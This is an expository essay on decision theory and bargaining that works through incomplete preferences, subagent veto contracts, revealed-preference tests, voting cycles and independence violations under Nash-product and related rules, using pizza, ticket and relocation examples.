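The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out a gap in this reasoning in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagined an agent that prefers a pizza with mushroom or pepperoni to plain cheese, and one with both toppings to one with either alone. It won't trade a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni pizza, or the reverse. Its two subagents each care about a different topping, and either can veto a trade.

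No series of trades can money-pump this agent as long as at least one subagent prefers more money to less. The agent only accepts trades that leave each subagent's utility the same or higher, and returning to where it started with less money would lower that subagent's utility.

But it has no utility function either. The agent refuses to swap in either direction, so a utility function would have to assign mushroom and pepperoni the same utility. If the mushroom pizza were then improved very slightly, say with a bit more cheese, it would have a higher utility than pepperoni, but the pepperoni-loving subagent would still veto the swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls this kind of improvement a sweetening. An indifferent agent would accept any sweetened swap, however small the sweetening, so refusing one is a sign that the agent has no preference between the pizzas, rather than being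 indifferent.

Wentworth also argued the converse, that a committee can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options. The smallest such committee has as many members as the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas. His main real-world example was a financial market. Traders only make trades they expect to benefit from, and they never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so what the market will accept depends on who has become rich so far. He left uncertainty as an open problem, though the multi-utility theorem had already solved much of the problem for lotteries with known probabilities.

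### The pizza contract

Four years later, Wentworth decided that he had been wrong. The AI researcher Nate Soares had persuaded him that subagents with vetoes would do better by making contracts with one another, and Wentworth and Lorell (2023) set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*. In their example, John and David are sharing a pizza and have the following utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
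|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

They start with a cheese pizza. Someone then offers, say three times, to replace their current pizza with one that has a random topping, and they accept only if both prefer the new one.

Both subagents like pepperoni more than mushroom, but the composite can't rank anchovy against either. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness, where the composite prefers B to A but can't rank some C against either. No utility function can represent these preferences, because C would need the same utility as both A and B, while B would need a higher utility than A.

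Strong incompleteness can prevent subagents from making a change they both want. If John and David have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. Each veto makes sense on its own, but together they block a route from mushroom to pepperoni, which both people prefer. To open that route, John could agree before any offers arrive to let anchovy replace mushroom, and David could agree to let pepperoni replace anchovy.

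Suppose there are three offers, and each is equally likely to be any of the four toppings other than cheese. The table below shows how often the pair ends up with each pizza and, in the last two columns, the change in each person's expected utility. All numbers are in 64ths.

| Who gives up their veto | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 9 | 14 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
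| John only | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 | +7 | −5 |
| David only | 4 | 4 | 19 | 37 | −5 | +10 |
| Both | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 | +1 | +7 |
| John always, David with probability 2/3 | 1 | 9 | 17 | 37 | +3 | +3 |

If both give up their vetoes, they both gain, but David gains very little. If his utility for anchovy were 3.9 instead of 3, he would be worse off, because the pair would get anchovy less often than with the vetoes.

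Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem by randomising. When John and David sign the contract, they draw lots to decide who gives up a veto, with probabilities that keep anchovy exactly as likely as it was without the contract. If anchovy would be less likely with both vetoes gone, as it is here, John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with a probability below 1. In the example, the probability of anchovy is 13/64 if David keeps his veto and 7/64 if he doesn't, so he gives it up with probability 2/3 to bring the overall probability back to 9/64. If anchovy would be more likely with both vetoes gone, David always gives up his and John sometimes keeps his. Since the chance of anchovy changes continuously with the probabilities of giving up a veto, they can always be chosen to keep it unchanged.

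Once anchovy is balanced, the contract only turns some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni pizzas, in 3 cases out of 64 here. David and John both gain from this, whatever their exact utilities, because both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They don't need an exchange rate between their utilities, or even to know how strong each other's preferences are.

If David loses his veto in the draw, the pair ranks all five pizzas: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he keeps it, they still can't rank anchovy against pepperoni, but a utility function can give the two the same number. In general, without strong incompleteness, if A is unranked against C, and C against D, then A must be unranked against D, because otherwise C would be unranked against both members of a ranked pair. The options therefore fall into groups of ties, and the groups can be put in order.

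### What the contract does and doesn't establish

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of subagents has an incentive to turn itself into a single utility maximiser. This is true in a weaker sense than the VNM theorem requires, because the argument covers a finite set of states and the "utility" of a state is just its position in the ranking. Suppose David has lost his veto, and the pair has to choose between a sure anchovy pizza, worth 3 to David and 1 to John, and a coin toss between sausage and cheese, worth 2 to each. David wants the anchovy and John wants the toss. Their ranking of the five pizzas doesn't determine which they choose, so the composite's preferences over lotteries are still incomplete. They could make further contracts about lotteries, but the argument doesn't guarantee that the resulting preferences would satisfy independence.

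The argument also doesn't determine which contract they sign. Balancing the anchovy gives both people 3/64, but Nash's rule, with the absence of a contract as the disagreement point, would have David give up his veto with probability 19/24. David would then gain 2.25/64 and John 4.5/64, and the product of their gains would be higher. Nash's rule also ranks this lottery over contracts strictly above every contract the lottery might produce, just as it ranked tossing a coin for the concert ticket above either outcome of the toss. So a contract that fills in the missing preferences can bring back the original puzzle.

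The argument also relies on John and David having the same beliefs about which offers are coming. If John expects many anchovy offers and David expects hardly any, John will think he is giving up a lot, and David will think he is getting little in return. There may be no probabilities that they both accept, although Wentworth and Lorell note that people who disagree can also bet with each other, which might make a deal possible. The multi-utility theorem doesn't cover differing beliefs either. Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that this case requires a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function.

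The contract must also be enforceable. If the last offer is pepperoni, the pair has anchovy, and David has lost his veto under the contract, keeping his word lowers his utility by a full unit, with no more offers to make up for it. If John expects David to break the contract, he has no reason to agree to anchovy in the first place.

Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that John and David are far-sighted when they sign the contract but short-sighted when they trade, since they never accept a worse pizza in the hope of swapping it for a better one. This makes sense if a designer or evolution sets the preferences in advance and a simpler agent does the trading, but it's a strange way for a person to behave.

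### Would a far-sighted agent need the contract?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks this short-sightedness is the whole problem. He had already argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can avoid exploitation without a utility function, and he had proposed using incomplete preferences to design an AI that doesn't resist being shut down. If such preferences always became complete, his design might not work.

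In the discussion of the pizza contract, Thornley suggested a different rule for agents with incomplete preferences. The agent compares whole sequences of trades, rejects any sequence if another available one is at least as good according to all its utility functions and better according to at least one, and picks arbitrarily from the rest. Suppose the agent has mushroom pizza and knows that it will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. Keeping the mushroom is worse according to every utility function than making both trades, so the agent won't keep it, and it gets the benefit of the contract without signing one.

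An agent that picked at random between unranked options might swap pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, which would leave it worse off in every respect. Thornley's rule also prevents this, because an agent that has given up pepperoni won't later choose mushroom.

Wentworth replied that the agent would have to know in advance which trades were coming, and that the small decision trees in these examples are a poor model of a world with many opportunities. He also noted that the agent in Thornley's counterexamples is only indifferent to completing its preferences, not opposed to it. Thornley answered that an uncertain agent can treat each plan as a lottery. If the pepperoni offer has only a 40% chance of following the anchovy, accepting the anchovy is worth 2.6 by David's utilities and 1.8 by John's, compared with 1 and 2 for keeping the mushroom. Neither plan is better by both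 sets of utilities, so the agent can pick either without making a mistake.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proved formal versions of this defence for decision trees of any size. His agents choose among whole plans that no other available plan beats, and they never end up with something they could have predictably improved on by their own preferences. Petersen also studied "trammelling", the worry that an agent avoiding bad sequences will gradually be forced to act as if its preferences were complete. He found that the effect is bounded. Suppose an agent can compare two jobs only if they are in the same city, and then prefers the one with the higher salary. It will rule out all but the best-paid job in each city, but its choice between cities stays as open as before.

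A commenter on Petersen's post objected that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent commits itself to a plan at the start. Wentworth asked whether the gaps would still show up in what the agent does, not only in the preferences its designer wrote down. That is a fair question, since an agent that picks a plan arbitrarily and sticks to it can look as if it wanted that plan all along. But Thornley's rule allows behaviour that is hard to fit with complete preferences. For example, an agent could swap a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one, swap back, and then turn down a slightly better anchovy pizza. The dispute still matters for Thornley's shutdown design, which he developed further in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025).

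Thornley and Petersen make a good case that a single agent can live with incomplete preferences. Their case is weaker for a composite agent whose subagents bargain. For John and David to follow the far-sighted rule, John has to accept an anchovy pizza, which he likes less than mushroom, and David later has to give the anchovy pizza up. A single agent only needs to remember its plan, but John needs a reason to believe that David will keep to theirs. Petersen himself distinguishes building a group out of subagents from building one agent with incomplete preferences. A far-sighted group still needs the contract, because its members have to bind themselves to the plan. If they can do that, they could also bargain once over complete policies, and a weighted sum of their utilities would then describe the policy they chose.

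## Check transitivity: comparing choices across menus

Subagents who follow a bargaining rule never get stuck the way subagents with vetoes do, but each agreement shows only what they chose from one menu. We have to compare agreements from different menus to find out whether the composite's preferences are transitive.

### Reading preferences from agreements

If Ana and Ben move to the town when they could have had the farm, they reveal a preference for the town. If a consistent couple chooses x from a menu that includes y, they won't choose y from another menu that includes x. This requirement is the weak axiom of revealed preference. The strong axiom also rules out longer cycles, such as choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x.

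*A Revealed Preference Analysis of Solutions to Simple Allocation Problems* (Kıbrıs, 2008) applies both axioms to a judge who divides a bankrupt firm's assets. Suppose the firm has $150 and owes $100 to one creditor and $200 to another. If the judge divides the money in proportion to the debts, the creditors get $50 and $100. Now suppose the second debt is only $100. The judge could still pay $50 and $100, but the proportional rule now requires $75 each, which was also possible before. So the judge has revealed a preference for each division over the other. A judge who pays the creditors equally, but never more than they are owed, chooses $75 each in both cases and passes the test.

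### Nash's condition is the same test

Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, show that Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives is equivalent to the weak axiom when menus are convex and the rule selects one point from each. This holds even though Nash's condition only compares a menu with a smaller part of the same menu. Suppose a couple chose x from one menu and a different point y from another, and both menus contained both points. The overlap of the two menus is also convex and contains x and y, so Nash's condition would require the couple to choose both points from it, which is impossible because the rule selects only one.

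On this reading, Nash's condition treats the two bargainers as a single decision-maker. His theorem thus assumes that their choices are consistent across menus, so it can't show that bargaining makes them consistent.

A group that passes the weak axiom can still have longer cycles in its preferences. Peters and Wakker prove that two bargainers who waste nothing can't have a cycle of three, but they construct a rule with a cycle of four, through the points (9, 1), (4, 8), (8, 4) and (1, 9). This rule is discontinuous. If small changes in the Pareto frontier always lead to small changes in the agreement, two bargainers can't have a cycle of any length.

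Three bargainers can. Suppose Carla joins Ana and Ben, and they use a rule that gives everyone a utility of at least 1 where possible. When one of them can't get more than 1, the rule favours one of the others: Ana if Ben is stuck at 1, Ben if Carla is, and Carla if Ana is. With utilities listed in the order Ana, Ben, Carla, the group chooses

- (2, 1, 1) over (1, 1, 2), because Ben is stuck,
- (1, 1, 2) over (1, 2, 1), because Ana is stuck, and
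- (1, 2, 1) over (2, 1, 1), because Carla is stuck.

Peters and Wakker also give a continuous rule for three bargainers that has a cycle, based on the economist David Gale's example of a shopper choosing among three goods.

These cycles can persist because the group can always choose a lottery. If the menu contained only the three options above, any choice would contradict one of the pairwise choices. But when lotteries are allowed, the group can avoid this contradiction by drawing lots among the three options, which gives everyone an expected utility of 4/3.

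*Rationality and Solutions to Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2012) studies menus without lotteries, where cycles are easier to rule out. It considers rules that waste nothing and leave everyone better off than disagreement would. For any number of bargainers, such a rule maximises a complete and transitive ranking if and only if it meets two conditions. First, an option chosen from a large menu must also be chosen when paired with any other option from that menu. Second, if two options tie as a pair, the rule must choose both or neither from any larger menu that contains them.

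Xu and Yoshihara then require that rescaling anyone's utilities not change the choice, and they add a mild form of continuity. Only the weighted Nash rules satisfy all of these conditions. The continuity has to be mild because no fully continuous choice function can avoid waste on every such menu, as *Revealed Group Preferences on Non-Convex Choice Problems* (Ok and Zhou, 1999) shows.

Rules that depend on an exchange rate between utilities can also pass the test. In 1994, Walter Bossert obtained a result similar to Peters and Wakker's, with monotonicity in place of continuity. Sánchez Antón (1996), in *Rationality of bargaining solutions*, then weakened the requirement that the bargainers waste nothing, so that the result also covers the equal-gains rule. That rule's choices fit a ranking of lotteries by the smaller of the two gains each offers.

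### The Nash product as a ranking of lotteries

Nash's rule maximises the product of the subagents' utility gains, and we can rank every lottery in which both gain by this product. For Ana and Ben, the product is 0.48 at the town and 0.25 at the coin toss between the city and the farm, so as a pair they prefer the town. The ranking is complete and transitive because it orders lotteries by a single number.

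The ranking is also continuous. As we raise the chance of the better lottery in a mixture of two, the product moves without jumps from the worse lottery's value to the better one's, so some mixture matches any given lottery ranked between them. For example, a lottery that gives the town with probability p and the flat otherwise has a product of 0.48p². This equals the coin toss's product of 0.25 when p is about 0.72, so the two lotteries then rank equally. An expected utility would rise in proportion to p, not p², which is why the ranking fails independence.

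The restriction to lotteries in which both gain matters because the product is 0 at the city, the farm and the flat. The city and the flat therefore rank equally, although Ana prefers the city and Ben is indifferent between them.

Choices don't reveal the whole ranking. Ranking by product ties the points (1, 2) and (2, 1), since both have a product of 2. But any convex menu that contains both also contains (1.5, 1.5), which has a product of 2.25, so Nash's rule never picks either point when both are available. Peters and Wakker note that the rule therefore never reveals a preference between them.

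The ranking also depends on the disagreement point. If the room from Ben's brother were worth only 0.5 to Ben, he would still rather have the town, but the product would be highest at a lottery with a 5/8 chance of the town and a 3/8 chance of the farm. That lottery was also available without the brother's offer, but the couple didn't choose it. So Nash's rule gives one transitive ranking for each disagreement point, and a couple can reverse their preferences when their fallback changes.

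Utility graphs cause trouble here too, because Nash's original condition links the agreements in two unrelated problems whenever one problem's graph fits inside the other's. De Clippel avoids this by stating the condition in terms of actual outcomes, so a smaller menu means that the couple can choose from fewer places to live, while their tastes stay the same.

In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura derived a ranking for society based on the product of people's gains, measured from an imagined outcome that is the worst for everybody. Their axioms were the Pareto principle, equal treatment of people, continuity, and a condition that the ranking of two lotteries depends only on people's preferences over those lotteries and the worst outcome. Yves Sprumont, in *Relative Nash welfarism*, measures gains from each person's own worst option instead. His central axiom is that adding an option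 doesn't change how society ranks two lotteries, as long as nobody thinks the new option is worse than their previous worst. Bossert and Peters (1998), in *Multi-Attribute Decision-Making in Individual and Social Choice*, start with one person weighing an option's attributes. They derive both multiplying and adding as ways to do this, and use them to justify the corresponding rules for groups.

### How Kalai-Smorodinsky reverses a preference

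The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can reverse a preference because the agreement it selects depends on each subagent's best available option. When the options are the city, the town and the farm, the rule selects the lottery with a 5/6 chance of the town and a 1/6 chance of the farm, which is worth 2/3 to each subagent.

Suppose the farmer now decides to sell only by a draw, in which the couple have a 1/6 chance of getting the farm. If they lose, they can still move to the town. The lottery they chose before is still available, but Ben can no longer get more than 2/3. The town gives Ana 80% of her greatest possible gain and Ben 90% of his new, smaller one. To equalise the fractions, they mix in a 1/11 chance of the city, and the agreement becomes

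(9/11, 6/11)

which gives each of them 9/11 of their greatest possible gain. They could have chosen this lottery before the farmer changed the terms. So they choose (2/3, 2/3) over (9/11, 6/11) from the first menu and do the opposite from the second, and no single ranking can explain both choices. Ben loses 0.12 and Ana gains 0.15, although the only options that disappeared were ones they had already turned down.

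Each of the other rules gives the same agreement in both cases. The couple move to the town under either Nash's rule or the raw sum, and they enter the farmer's draw under equal gains.

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the couple's preference between two lotteries depends on what else is on the menu, so they don't have one set of preferences over lotteries. One could still defend the rule on the grounds that what Ben could have had is relevant to what he can fairly claim, which many people would accept as a reason in a negotiation.

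### Why two options can't tell the rules apart

The reversals disappear if the couple chooses between only two options at a time, without lotteries. Let the options be (a, b) and (c, d), with all four utilities above a disagreement point of (0, 0). Suppose Ana prefers the first, so a > c, and Ben prefers the second, so d > b. Ana's best possible utility is then a, and Ben's is d.

Under Nash's rule, Ana and Ben choose the first option if ab > cd. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, we find the fraction of their greatest gain that each would get, and compare the options by the smaller fraction. The first option gives Ana all of her greatest gain and Ben b/d of his, while the second gives Ana c/a of hers and Ben all of his. So they choose the first if b/d > c/a, which is the same condition as ab > cd. The relative utilitarian rule adds the fractions, and since 1 + b/d > c/a + 1 exactly when b/d > c/a,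 it also gives the same condition.

With two options, all three rules favour whoever would lose the larger fraction of their gain by giving way, so they make the same choice. Since the Nash product can't produce a cycle, pairwise choices under the other two rules can't either. The rules can only differ on larger menus.

For example, take X = (1, 0.5) and Y = (0.7, 0.7), and add one more option that nobody ends up choosing:

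| Menu | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Relative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | X | X | X |
| X, Y and (0, 1) | X | Y | X |
| X, Y and (2, 0) | X | X | Y |

In the second row, Ben's best option improves. This makes 0.5 a smaller fraction of the most he could get, so under Kalai-Smorodinsky the couple switch to Y to compensate him. In the third row, Ana's best option improves. Under the relative utilitarian rule, this halves the weight of each unit of her utility, so the couple switch to Y, which leaves her worse off.

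Peitler, who defends the relative utilitarian rule, accepts this kind of switch. On Peitler's definition, a rule is rational if some VNM preference explains the choice from each menu, even if the preference differs between menus. The definition still rules out choosing the coin toss for the concert ticket from a single menu, since no VNM preference can explain that choice. But a composite whose preferences change with the menu is really a different agent for each menu, and letting preferences vary with the problem weakens the test a great deal. Kıbrıs shows that if the judge's preferences may depend on what the creditors are owed, every way of dividing the assets counts as maximising something.

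In practice, it can be hard to tell which rule a group is using. *Consistency of data with bargaining theories* (2014) examines what an observer who doesn't know people's utilities can infer from how they divide money. If the disagreement point is fixed and the divisions fit Nash's rule, the raw sum or equal gains, the same utility functions make them fit the other two rules.

### Majority voting can go round in circles

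Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all want a single concert ticket and decide by majority vote. The group ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M when at least two of them like L at least as much as M. This ranking is complete. Like unanimity, it also satisfies independence, because mixing a third lottery into both L and M doesn't change any votes.

Now consider three lotteries, with each person's chance of getting the ticket:

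| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| M | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| N | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Ben and Carla vote for M over L. Ana and Carla vote for N over M. Ana and Ben vote for L over N. The group's preferences form a cycle even though each member's preferences satisfy all four VNM axioms.

Every lottery over who gets the ticket loses to some other lottery. If one person has a positive chance, the other two will vote to split that chance equally between themselves. The group therefore has no best option.

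A version of the concert-ticket puzzle also arises here. A draw that gives each person a 1/3 chance beats giving the ticket to Ana, because Ben and Carla both prefer the draw. Likewise, it beats giving the ticket to Ben or to Carla. Yet the three outright gifts are tied with one another, because in each comparison one person prefers the first gift, one prefers the second and one doesn't care.

Majority voting satisfies independence, so the puzzle must come from a failure of transitivity. Giving the ticket to Carla is tied with giving it to Ben and with giving it to Ana. By independence, a coin toss between Ben and Carla is also tied with giving it to Carla. If the group's indifference were transitive, the toss would be tied with giving the ticket to Ana. But Ben and Carla both vote for the toss over giving the ticket to Ana, so the toss wins and the group's indifference is not transitive.

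### Independence without transitivity

Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, work out what remains of expected utility theory when independence is the only one of the four axioms left. They consider any ranking that satisfies independence and counts each lottery as at least as good as itself. For every such ranking, there is a collection of coalitions, each of them a set of utility functions, such that

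L ≽ M exactly when every coalition contains some u with E_L[u] ≥ E_M[u]

The agent likes L at least as much as M unless every member of some coalition strictly prefers M. In majority voting among three people, the coalitions are the three possible pairs. In a committee where everyone has a veto, each member is a coalition of one.

Hara and colleagues then add the other axioms back, starting with continuity. If the ranking is also complete, any two coalitions must share a member. Otherwise one coalition could block L while the other blocked M, and the agent would have no preference. If the ranking is continuous and transitive instead, we can take every coalition to have one member, which gives the multi-utility theorem again. With all the axioms, only one utility function remains.

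They also study weaker forms of transitivity for rankings that are complete, continuous and independent. One requires only that strict preference be transitive. The agent then behaves like a single coalition, and strictly prefers one lottery to another only if every member does. Ana and Ben would accept the same strict improvements as they did with vetoes, but would treat all their disagreements as ties.

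A still weaker requirement is that strict preferences never form a cycle. To meet it, all the coalitions must share at least one member. Whenever the group strictly prefers L to M, everyone in some coalition does too, including the shared member. Each step in a chain of strict preferences therefore raises that member's expected utility, so the chain can never return to its start. Majority voting among three members doesn't meet the requirement, because nobody belongs to all three pairs.

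With finitely many prizes, no lottery gives the shared member more expected utility than their favourite prize, so the group never strictly prefers a lottery to that prize. If a group has complete and continuous preferences and ranks a fair draw above every prize received for certain, its preferences must either contain cycles or violate independence.

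## Check independence: coin flips against sure options

When the pair with the concert ticket ranks lotteries by the Nash product, its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. But the pair prefers a coin toss to either of its possible results, which no expected-utility maximiser does, so its preferences must violate independence.

### Where the Nash product breaks the axiom

Let A be the outcome in which the first person gets the ticket and B the outcome in which the second does. Their utilities are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The Nash product is 0 for A, 0 for B and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for the fair toss. The contradiction takes four steps:

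1. A and B have the same product, so A ∼ B.
2. Mix each of them with A in equal parts. Independence requires ½A + ½A ∼ ½B + ½A.
3. The left side is just A, and the right side is the fair toss. So the pair should find the toss exactly as good as giving the first person the ticket.
4. The toss has a product of 1/4 and A has a product of 0, so the pair strictly prefers the toss.

The contradiction remains without the zeros, which also made the city and the flat tie for Ana and Ben. Suppose the loser gets a signed poster worth 0.2. The two outright gifts are then worth (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), so each has a product of 0.2. The toss is worth 0.6 to each person, so its product is 0.36, and the same four steps lead to a contradiction.

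The preference for tossing is also strong. *On The Independence Axiom* discusses a defence of the axiom that uses a parent who has one car to give and two children. On this defence, a preference counts only if the agent would give up some chance of something important to satisfy it. The parent may like the idea of a coin toss, but not that much. The pair with the ticket and the poster would give up such a chance. If both prizes are still there after the toss with probability r, the product is (0.6r)², which exceeds 0.2 whenever r is above 0.745. So the pair would accept a 25% risk of losing both prizes to avoid handing out the ticket directly. Without the poster, it would accept any risk short of certainty.

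Other rules give the following scores to the original ticket problem:

| What the rule maximises | Ticket to either person | Fair toss |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 0 | 1/4 |
| Smaller gain (Kalai-Smorodinsky, equal gains) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sum of gains (raw or relative) | 1 | 1 |

Only the sums treat the toss and the gifts as equally good.

### Why a product rewards mixing

Take two options worth (a, b) and (c, d), and a lottery that gives the first with probability p and the second otherwise. Multiplying out the two expected utilities gives

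product of the lottery = p·ab + (1 − p)·cd − p(1 − p)(a − c)(b − d)

The first two terms add up to the average of the two options' products, and an expected utility would contain only these terms. The third term causes the problem. If the subagents disagree about which option is better, (a − c) and (b − d) have opposite signs, so the third term increases the lottery's product. For the ticket, this increase is the whole product, p(1 − p).

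If the subagents agree, the third term is a penalty instead, which is why a lottery between the town and the flat had a product of 0.48p² and not 0.48p. But the penalty can't reverse a preference that the subagents share. If both prefer L to M, both still do after we mix a third lottery into each, so the product also ranks the mixture with L higher. The Nash product can therefore violate independence only where the subagents disagree.

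We can also see this on a graph, where points with the same product form a curve that bends towards the origin. A straight line between two points on the curve passes through points with a higher product, and the lotteries over those two options lie on that line. With a sum, the points that tie already form a straight line, so mixing them leaves the sum unchanged.

Many other functions have this kind of curve. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, looked for a reasonable replacement for independence in decisions made for a whole society. They kept continuity and the requirement that society favour whatever makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. They then added two conditions for cases where society is indifferent between L and M:

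- *Mixture symmetry*: society is also indifferent between a lottery with a 1/3 chance of L and a 2/3 chance of M and the lottery with those chances swapped. The same holds for any other pair of chances.
- *Randomization preference*: if one person strictly prefers L and another strictly prefers M, society strictly prefers an equal mixture to either.

Epstein and Segal prove that a complete and transitive ranking meets all these conditions if and only if it follows a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, one that increases in each of them and has the same kind of curvature as the product. The two-person Nash product is one example. For two people, a simple family of such functions is

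λ(a² + b²) + 2ab, with λ at least 0 and below 1

At λ = 0, this ranks lotteries as the Nash product does. At λ = 1, it equals (a + b)², which ranks them as the raw sum does. Giving the ticket outright scores λ and the toss scores (1 + λ)/2, so the toss scores higher by (1 − λ)/2. The violation shrinks steadily as λ rises and disappears only at λ = 1.

If one person wants the ticket more, the curvature also determines how far the odds should favour that person. *Fair Bias* (Segal 2004) considers two people who value an indivisible good at u and v. If the first person gets the good with probability p, the Nash product is p(1 − p)uv, which is highest at p = 1/2 whatever u and v are. Maximising the sum of the square roots of the two expected utilities instead gives each person a chance proportional to their valuation. If the good is worth 30 to the first person and 15 to the second, their chances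 are 2/3 and 1/3.

Segal prefers the square-root rule, partly because of an example about a volcanic island. 100 people are trapped at the north end and 50 at the south end, and a rescue boat has time for one trip. If the boat has 50 seats, going north with probability 2/3 gives everyone the same chance of rescue. A boat with 100 seats could save more people in the north but no more in the south, so it seems that the probability of going north should rise. It rises to 4/5 under the square-root rule but stays at 2/3 under the Nash product. This objection to the Nash product is fair when survival is worth the same to everyone. But if the subagents' utilities have no common scale, there is no basis for saying that one wants the ticket twice as much as the other, so it is right to ignore u and v.

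### Peitler's test with and without lotteries

Nash's rule, as originally stated, applies only to menus that already contain every lottery over their options. On such menus, we never see the rule choose before and after lotteries become available, so we can't observe whether it favours randomising. Peitler makes the comparison explicit. Let S be a menu of utility pairs and conv S the same menu with all lotteries added, and let f(S) be the set of pairs that a rule selects from S. The "no benefit of randomization" axiom requires that

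f(S) ⊆ f(conv S)

The axiom requires anything the group would choose without lotteries to remain among its choices when lotteries become available. It allows the group to choose new lotteries too, because these may tie with the old choices.

The proof that Nash's rule and Kalai-Smorodinsky both fail uses a single family of menus. For each number x between 0 and 1, the menu contains every pair of utilities between 0 and 1 in which at least one person gets x or less. On a graph, this is a square with a smaller square missing from its top right corner.

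Without lotteries, the highest Nash product is x, at the two outer corners (1, x) and (x, 1). With lotteries, the group can toss a coin between these corners, which gives each person an expected utility of (1 + x)/2. The product is then (1 + x)²/4, which exceeds x by (1 − x)²/4. If x is 0.5, the product rises from 0.5 to 0.5625. So Nash's rule now selects the coin toss instead of either corner.

Peitler uses a version of Kalai-Smorodinsky, due to Xu and Yoshihara, that selects (x, x), the best equal split, from the menu without lotteries. With lotteries, it selects the same coin toss as Nash's rule, so it fails independence too. It would still fail if it selected the outer corners from the menu without lotteries, because it selects only the toss when lotteries are added.

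The result is damaging because even a group whose preferences changed from menu to menu could pass this test. A companion axiom requires any rule that selects two options from a menu with lotteries to select every mixture of them too. Both rules satisfy it trivially because they never select two options from such a menu.

### Atlanta, Boston and California

The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant drew the opposite lesson in 2022. He accepted that bargaining agents violate independence and concluded that the axiom should go. He proposed a weaker standard, which he called geometric rationality. An agent meets it if there is a probability distribution P over utility functions with values between 0 and 1 such that

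L ≼ M exactly when G[E_L(U)] ≤ G[E_M(U)]

Here E_L(U) is the expected value of the utility function U under lottery L, and G is the geometric mean over the utility functions, weighted by P. For two subagents with equal weight, the geometric mean is √(ab), which ranks lotteries the same way as the product ab. With unequal weights, it becomes the weighted Nash rule. If P puts all its weight on one utility function, the agent is an ordinary VNM agent, so every VNM agent with utilities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 is also geometrically rational.

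Garrabrant averages over chance first and then multiplies across subagents, and the order matters. Suppose the pair with the ticket instead multiplied first, giving each outcome the utility ab, and then averaged over chance. Both outcomes of the toss would have a product of 0, so the toss would be worth 0. That agent would satisfy every VNM axiom, but it would be indifferent between a 50% chance for each person and a certain gift to one of them.

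Garrabrant's main example is a married couple. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob wants to move to Boston. Bob cares more about the choice than Alice does, so they would pick Boston. But Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would prefer California to either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. If he gets the offer, they will go to California. Otherwise, Garrabrant thinks they should go to Atlanta, because Bob already gets what he wants in most possible futures.

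He gives no utilities, but the following ones fit the story:

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Boston | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| California | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.3096 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.288 |

Boston is better than Atlanta when we compare them alone, but Atlanta is the better fallback once we mix an 80% chance of California into both. This reversal violates independence.

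This happens because the product depends on proportional gains. With no chance of California, choosing Atlanta over Boston doubles Alice's utility, but choosing Boston would multiply Bob's by 2.67. With an 80% chance of California, Atlanta raises Alice's expected utility by a fifth, while Boston would raise Bob's by only about an eighth.

To find where they switch, let q be the chance of the offer. The products are

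Atlanta as the fallback: (0.6 − 0.3q)(0.3 + 0.7q)

Boston as the fallback: 0.3(0.8 + 0.2q)

They are equal when 7q² − 9q + 2 = 0, which factorises as (7q − 2)(q − 1) = 0. So the couple switch from Boston to Atlanta when the chance of the offer passes 2/7, or about 29%. The other root is q = 1, where the fallback no longer matters.

The effect remains if Alice and Bob can also randomise between the two cities. With no prospect of California, they would choose a lottery with a 70% chance of Boston, which gives a utility product of 0.2535. As q, the chance of the California offer, rises, the probability of Boston in the best fallback lottery falls, reaching zero at q = 7/12. If they added their utilities instead of multiplying them, Boston would remain the better fallback at every q below 1.

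### Is fairness a good enough reason?

Economists had argued about such cases for decades. In 1955 John Harsanyi applied the VNM axioms to society as a whole to argue for adding up people's utilities. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to this use of the axioms. In his example, as Epstein and Segal restate it, a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen or draw lots. If it is indifferent about who gets the good, independence requires it to be indifferent between these two policies. But many people think drawing lots is better, because it gives both citizens a chance.

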